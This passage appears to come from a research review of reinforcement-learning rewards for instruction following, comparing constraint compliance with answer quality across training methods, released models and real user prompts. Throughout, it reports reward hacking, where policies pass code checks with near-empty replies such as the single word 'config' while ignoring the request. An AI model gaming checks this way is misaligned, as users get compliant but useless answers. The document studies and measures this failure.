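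CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in compliance and all of the quality. Some of the compliance it gave up was worth little. On prompts where a policy went from failing to passing, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and 0.28 under CALIF. On prompts the policy already passed before training, IF-RLVR still lowered quality by an average of 1.26 points, while CALIF left it almost unchanged. On one of these prompts, the user wanted a Python function explained without using any word more than five times. The IF-RLVR policy passed by replying with the single word "config", while the CALIF policy passed with a three-sentence explanation of the function.

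The effect extended to requirements that no program had checked in training. Across three benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF beat the starting policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR beat it in 14. A stronger KL penalty was less effective than CALIF. On Qwen3-1.7B, the penalty that restored the original quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF reached 28.78.

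Both bounds were necessary. Quality on Qwen3-1.7B fell to 2.16 without the lower bound, the same as under IF-RLVR, and to 3.51 without the upper bound. CALIF also relies on the starting policy already answering the plain request well, because an answer much more natural than the policy's own sample gets no reward.

### Rewards that also check content

A developer can instead put more of the task into the constraints. VERIF checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a judge, and its reward covers style and content as well as form. Peng and colleagues used it to train two policies on 22,000 instructions that averaged 6.2 constraints each.

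| Policy | IFEval (strict) | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.4 → 84.5 | 40.3 → 54.0 | 33.2 → 54.7 | 7.9 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 → 75.6 | 32.7 → 41.9 | 16.9 → 26.5 | 16.6 → 15.5 |

The training instructions were all in English and had a single turn, yet the policies improved on multilingual conversations and on following system prompts.

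Tülu's AlpacaEval score rose under VERIF and fell under IF-RLVR, but the runs began at different stages, so the results don't necessarily conflict. VERIF's run started before Tülu's preference training, when the policy had little chat quality to lose, and ended at 22.0. The IF-RLVR run started after preference training and ended at 21.3. The two teams report different AlpacaEval scores for the earlier policy (7.9 and 12.4), so the final scores aren't strictly comparable. Nobody has shown that VERIF would preserve a score of 33.5. The better evidence that it preserves chat quality comes from the reasoning model, which lost only about a point.

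Removing either part of VERIF made the Tülu policy worse. With code checks alone, the policy scored 74.7 on IFEval, and its score on CFBench, a benchmark that includes soft constraints, fell from 63 before training to 59. With the judge checking every constraint, it scored 81.7 on IFEval. The reward rose faster with judge checks alone than with code checks alone. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because a judge is easier to exploit.

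A task in LIFT-Bench, a benchmark by Goldstein and colleagues, gives a topic and usually an outline for a document, and attaches constraints to particular sections. (This LIFT is unrelated to the 2024 method of the same name for word limits.) One example asks for an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships whose history section must trace the tournament's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code checks the language and how often the word appears, and a judge checks the content. A companion set, LIFT-Train, contains 34,258 training tasks scored the same way.

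Attaching constraints to sections makes the tasks easier for strong models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the 604 tasks with outlines but 0.71 on the 180 tasks without them, where every constraint applies to the whole answer. The difference remained for most models among tasks with ten or fewer constraints.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train:

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
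|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (Ai2) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Answers did not collapse under LIFT-Train as they had under IFTrain, even when the researchers used only tasks without outlines. But LIFT-Train raised scores on tests other than LIFT-Bench by only about a point or less, which on IFBench is two or three prompts. The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench also calls for some caution, because the same judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored both the training and the test.

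That judge misses many violations. In a sample of 305 verdicts, it passed 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as violations and failed only 6 of the 227 that they had marked as compliant. When it was given the whole request and the whole document instead of the relevant section, it passed 68 of the 78 violations.

The reward also depends less on content than its design suggests. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other 90% covers capital letters, emoji and word counts as well as the judged requirements. A policy could in principle earn a fair share of the reward with very little content, though the training runs showed no sign of this.

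### Effects on reasoning and later training

Training on constraint checks can also change how a policy handles other tasks. In August 2026, Wei and colleagues, whose math training left policies always or never complying on many prompts, reported the reverse experiment. They trained a policy with IF-RLVR, giving a reward only when an answer met every constraint, and then tested it on competition mathematics. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell steadily as training went on.

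The policy had largely stopped working through the problems. It began with a step-by-step derivation less often and usually opened with the result instead. Probabilities changed most at the first token, where IF-RLVR made "Answer" the most likely opening, while math training favored "Alright" or "To". Forcing the IF-RLVR policies to start in the old way let them solve more problems within 32 attempts. The policies therefore kept much of their ability to solve the problems, but rarely chose the opening that led to it.

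The order of training stages therefore matters. When Wei and colleagues continued an IF-RLVR policy with math training, the share of problems with both successful and failed attempts, the only ones GRPO can learn from, fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The policy did improve, solving 47.7% of the problems on every attempt, but it failed 50.8% on every attempt. When math training came first, IF-RLVR then sharply reduced the math score. A KL penalty strong enough to protect that score also gave the smallest gains in compliance.

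A user who attaches a constraint to a math problem needs an answer that is both correct and compliant. On MathIF, IF-RLVR raised compliance from 25.0% to 43.1%, while correctness barely changed, from 35.9% to 37.7%. The share of answers that were both correct and compliant rose only from 9.4% to 14.8%. If correctness and compliance were independent, that share would have risen from 9.0% to 16.2%, so it is low mostly because each requirement is hard to meet on its own. Wei and colleagues ran each setting once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

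### Using a reward model only for quality

A preference reward that detects violations poorly may still help protect quality. To prefer a real explanation to "config", a reward model only has to recognize an empty answer, not check whether any word appears six times. This is much easier than making the close comparisons in Precise IF or IF-RewardBench.

CALIF is the clearest evidence for this. Its likelihood bonus depends only on the request, so it can't reflect whether an answer broke a constraint. The bonus still kept quality at its original level while the verifiers raised compliance. The gate on Tülu's reward, which used an ordinary preference model, also recovered most of the lost chat quality.

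For this to work, the verifiers must settle compliance before the reward model has any influence. One such reward is

$$r = v_{\text{all}}\,\big(1 + b\,\mathbf{1}[S>\theta]\big)$$

where $v_{\text{all}}$ is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint, S is the preference score, θ a threshold and b a bonus. A violation earns 0 however polished it is, and the reward model affects only the order of compliant answers. A developer can apply the same rule in best-of-N by discarding every answer that fails a check and letting the reward model choose among the rest. In the earlier group of four tide answers, this returns the plain one, although it had the lowest score.

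The reward model's biases still affect how compliant answers are scored. A preference for length would push these answers towards the word limit, which may be harmless. But if the check for "gravity" passes "gravitational", a preference for polished physics could teach the policy to use that loophole. Policies that rarely comply would also need partial credit early in training.

None of these experiments varied how well the reward model detects violations. To test whether this matters, a developer could train the same policy twice with the same verifiers, using a reward model that is strong on Precise IF in one run and, in the other, one that is weak on it but equally good at judging general quality. If both policies ended with similar compliance and quality, a weak score on Precise IF would be no reason to reject a reward model for use alongside verifiers.

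## Observations of released models and real user requests

Most of the training experiments used small policies and changed one part of the reward at a time. Released models are larger and more varied, and people use them for real work. Studying them can show whether high compliance and poor answers occur together in practice, but it can rarely show which reward is responsible.

### Compliance and quality in frontier models

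In the October 2026 paper that introduced CALIF, Yoon and colleagues also tested frontier models on Ai2's IFBench. They used code to measure constraint satisfaction, with loose scoring. To measure quality, they had three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how well each answer served the request from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings.

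When the researchers removed the constraints and sent only the requests, every model they compared got high ratings, so the low ratings don't come from a lack of general ability. Adding the constraints lowered quality, and the models with the highest constraint satisfaction lost the most quality.

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which averaged 2.00. The code counted this as a success. A proper explanation containing five numbers would also have met the constraint, so quality fell far more than it had to.

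Some of the pattern across models would appear even if no model did this. Obeying an awkward constraint can lower the quality of an answer, and a model that ignores the constraint avoids that loss. Suppose every model scores 9 without constraints and obeying one lowers the score by 2 points on average. A model that complies half the time then averages 8.0, and one that complies 80% of the time averages 7.4, even though both answer as well as the constraints allow.

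One could separate this unavoidable loss from neglect of the task by comparing only compliant answers to the same prompts. Yoon and colleagues did something similar for the small policies they trained, but they report averages for the frontier models. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) instead derives the constraints from answers that already solve the task, so a good compliant answer is known to exist and any loss after adding the constraints is avoidable.

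The quality ratings could also be wrong. The judges received the request without the constraint, so they might mark down an odd feature that the user had asked for. Their instructions were also to reward depth and creativity, which favors fuller answers. At least one example suggests that they can distinguish an odd format from an empty answer. A user wanted four musical terms defined in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 6 to a list that used the marks and defined each term, 5 to an ordinary answer that left the marks out, and 1 to a list of the marks and the bare terms. A sample of human ratings would be a better check, particularly for moderate losses of quality, since an explanation like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is clearly bad without one.

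### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

Ai2 published its Olmo 3 models at several stages of training, which allowed Yoon and colleagues to compare three pairs of checkpoints, each with one checkpoint from after DPO and one from after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints on IFBench but answered the requests less well. The earlier checkpoint, given only the request, also assigned lower probability to the later checkpoint's answers, as happened under IF-RLVR in Yoon and colleagues' own experiments.

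Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) includes scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers whose prompts don't come from IFBench. In the table, SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

| Olmo 3 Think model and stage | IFEval | IFBench (Ai2) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, after SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| 32B, after DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
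| 32B, after 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B, after SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| 7B, after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |

DPO raised the 32B model's chat score on AlpacaEval by 9.5 points but lowered its score on IFEval, which measures compliance with instructions, by 3.3. Reinforcement learning then raised the IFEval score far above its level before DPO, while the AlpacaEval score fell back to exactly where it had been before DPO. AlpacaEval scores vary by about 1.2 points between runs, which is too little to explain that 9.5-point fall.

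The DPO stage also trained on a signal that didn't measure compliance with constraints. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model probably complied more often, but the labels depended on which model wrote the answer, not on whether the answer complied. IFBench scores dropped slightly at this stage, by 5 to 8 prompts out of 300, which could be chance.

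The 7B model doesn't fit the pattern as well. Reinforcement learning raised its IFBench score by 13 points without lowering its AlpacaEval score, so any harm to its answers doesn't show up on ordinary chat requests. Perhaps its training stopped too early for a drop to appear, since about half of the 32B model's 9.5-point drop came after step 750.

The results for the three pairs are consistent with reward hacking. Results on the constraint checks, which counted towards the reward, improved, while answers to the same prompts became worse. The same happened in the controlled IF-RLVR experiments.

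The Olmo 3 results can't prove that the constraint checks caused the drop in quality. The reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and combined rewards from verifiers with rewards from a language-model judge. The 32B model also improved at mathematics and on safety tests over the same steps. Training on long mathematical solutions could have changed its style of answering, or the judge that scored chat answers could have rewarded something that the AlpacaEval judge scores poorly. Ai2 released the training prompts, so another group could repeat the run without the instruction-following prompts. If quality still fell just as much, the constraint checks would not be the cause.

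Ai2 also left out the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimization. The lower quality ratings on IFBench cast some doubt on that, but they don't show that a KL penalty would have helped. In Yoon and colleagues' test on a small model, a penalty strong enough to protect quality removed nearly all the gain in compliance.

Researchers can sometimes see which goal a model prioritizes without knowing its training data. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, as their own IF-RLVR policies did. They had not trained the Qwen model, so they could not determine the cause from its behavior alone.

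### Current IFBench scores

In mid-2025, most leading models scored below 50% on IFBench, with OpenAI's o3 an exception. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking by an independent testing company, ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. The three are effectively tied, because the gap between first and second is about one prompt in 300 and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

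These scores count only whether the constraints were met, so the five-number reply from DeepSeek V4 Pro rates as highly as a full explanation. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports use this score alone to assess instruction following. A developer who wants to do well on it has little reason to protect the quality of the answer. The rise in scores since 2025 shows that models have become much better at meeting unusual formal constraints, but not how many of the successful answers would satisfy a user.

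A high score also reflects only one wording of each prompt. Dong and colleagues argue that near-ceiling IFEval scores may not carry over to real use, where people vary the phrasing and context of their requests. They generate "cousin" prompts, which express similar intentions with small differences, and measure whether a model succeeds on all of them. This measure is stricter than average accuracy, because a model that independently followed each of five variants 90% of the time would follow all five only 59% of the time.

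### Rewards described in technical reports

Several recent technical reports describe instruction-following rewards that do not use learned reward models. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the rewards come from checking or executing the policy's output instead of judging it. For instruction-following prompts, the developers run constraint checkers from Pyatkin and colleagues. The training mixture includes 60,000 single-turn instruction-following prompts that the developers wrote.

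The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 steps of training on constraint prompts from Olmo 3's public data. The reward rises from 0 to 10 with the share of constraints an answer meets, while the final evaluation gives credit only for meeting all of them. The developers chose fixed verifiers over a learned reward model, and write that this avoids reward hacking on long reasoning traces.

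That is only partly right, because the developers followed the IF-RLVR recipe, which can reward answers that meet the constraints but ignore the request. They would need to measure response quality separately to show that their policy avoided this.

Both projects also rely on Ai2's public work, one on its checkers and the other on its training prompts. Sharing this work saves a lot of effort, but any mistake or gap in it can pass into several models at once.

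Code checks can also filter training data instead of serving as a reward. *K2-Horizon* (2026), another family of open models, used prompts with one to five constraints from 37 types. A response was kept for pre-training only if code confirmed that it met every constraint. This filter doesn't test content either, so an empty but compliant response would pass. The risk is smaller, though, because the model that writes the responses isn't trained to pass the filter. The median response was 465 tokens long, so most responses evidently contained more than a few required words.

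These descriptions suggest that developers often prefer to check compliance directly when a constraint is checkable. They don't show that a reward model would have done worse, because none of these projects describes training the same policy both ways. They also don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their closed models.

### What users and developers ask for

Most benchmarks build prompts around a list of constraints. For *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead extracted constraints from messages that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed coding, toxic and non-English requests. A language model then estimated how likely each remaining request was to contain constraints, and they kept the 10% with the highest estimates. GPT-4o split these requests into separate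 constraints.

The result was 7,523 requests with 24,731 different constraints, an average of 3.25 per request. One user wanted "a 100 words summary explaining computer science, considering high school student", which constrains both length and audience. Because the researchers selected requests for having constraints, the average doesn't show how common constraints are among all requests. The researchers also chose the 10% cutoff themselves and dropped the rare requests with more than eight constraints.

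Another language model sorted the constraints into eight kinds:

| Kind | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Elements or ideas that the answer must contain or leave out |
| Focus or emphasis | Topics to which the answer should give priority |
| Length | Limits on words, characters and so on |
| Format and structure | Layout, such as tables or bullet points |
| Style and tone | Formality, mood and manner |
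| Persona and role | A character or expertise to adopt |
| Quality | Coherence, accuracy or clarity |
| Editing | What to change or keep in an existing text |

The first two kinds, which both concern content, were the most common, and editing was the rarest. A function can search for a required word, but it can't easily confirm that a travel essay mentions a food's peculiar smell or emphasizes one topic enough.

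Among the 14 language models that Lior and colleagues tested, compliance was lowest on length constraints, followed by format. Manual inspection found many failures on exact counts of words, syllables or characters. Code checks these constraints best, so even a reward limited to code would address some of the most frequent violations. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses and also ranked first among the models tested. Three other judges also ranked it first on a sample of 500 requests, so bias towards its own answers probably doesn't explain its rank, although it could still have miscounted words when judging.

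Even the strongest models missed at least one constraint on 25% to 30% of requests. As the number of constraints per request grew, the models met about the same share of them, but meeting all of them became harder.

The Chatbot Arena messages come from a dataset published in 2023 and represent only one kind of prompt. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collects 57,640 prompts that developers had written into Python programs on GitHub. Software sends these prompts repeatedly with different inputs, and another program often has to read the answers, so an answer that violates a constraint can break an application.

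The developers' prompts contained an average of 2.28 constraints. About 27% had none, nearly 14% had five or more, and one had 155. Excluding the prompts without constraints, the average was about 3.1, close to the 3.25 in the Chatbot Arena requests, although the two studies define constraints differently. About 31% of the prompts told the model not to do something. Of the prompts written for the chat interface, roughly 61% consisted of a system message followed by a user message. The dedicated reward models on IF-RewardBench ranked answers little better than chance when prompts had this structure.

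A language model did the labelling in this study too. One expert reviewed 100 prompts and found that 89.8% of the instruction-type labels were correct. The sample also leaves out companies' private code and projects that use other programming languages or interfaces.

Both collections suggest that a reward model should be able to handle several constraints at once, but Precise IF adds only one constraint to each prompt and IFBench (Ai2) adds at most two. Xu and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks for policies, adding that real requests often combine format rules with instructions about meaning, while most benchmarks test one or the other.

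Neither study measured what share of constraints code could check. The developers' prompts allow a very rough estimate. Constraints make up 33.3% of the instructions in those prompts, and output format requirements make up 9.7%, so about 29% of the constraints concern format. Code can check only some of these, along with some other constraints, such as numerical length limits. But "don't make the answers too long", an example from the collection, gives no number for code to compare an answer's length with.

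It would be fairly easy to measure directly what share of constraints code can check. A language model could try to write a checking function for each of the 24,731 constraints in the Chatbot Arena requests, and people could test a sample of the functions on answers that follow or violate the constraints. The measurement should weight each constraint by how often users ask for it, because a checker for word limits may be useful far more often than one for an unusual rhyme scheme.
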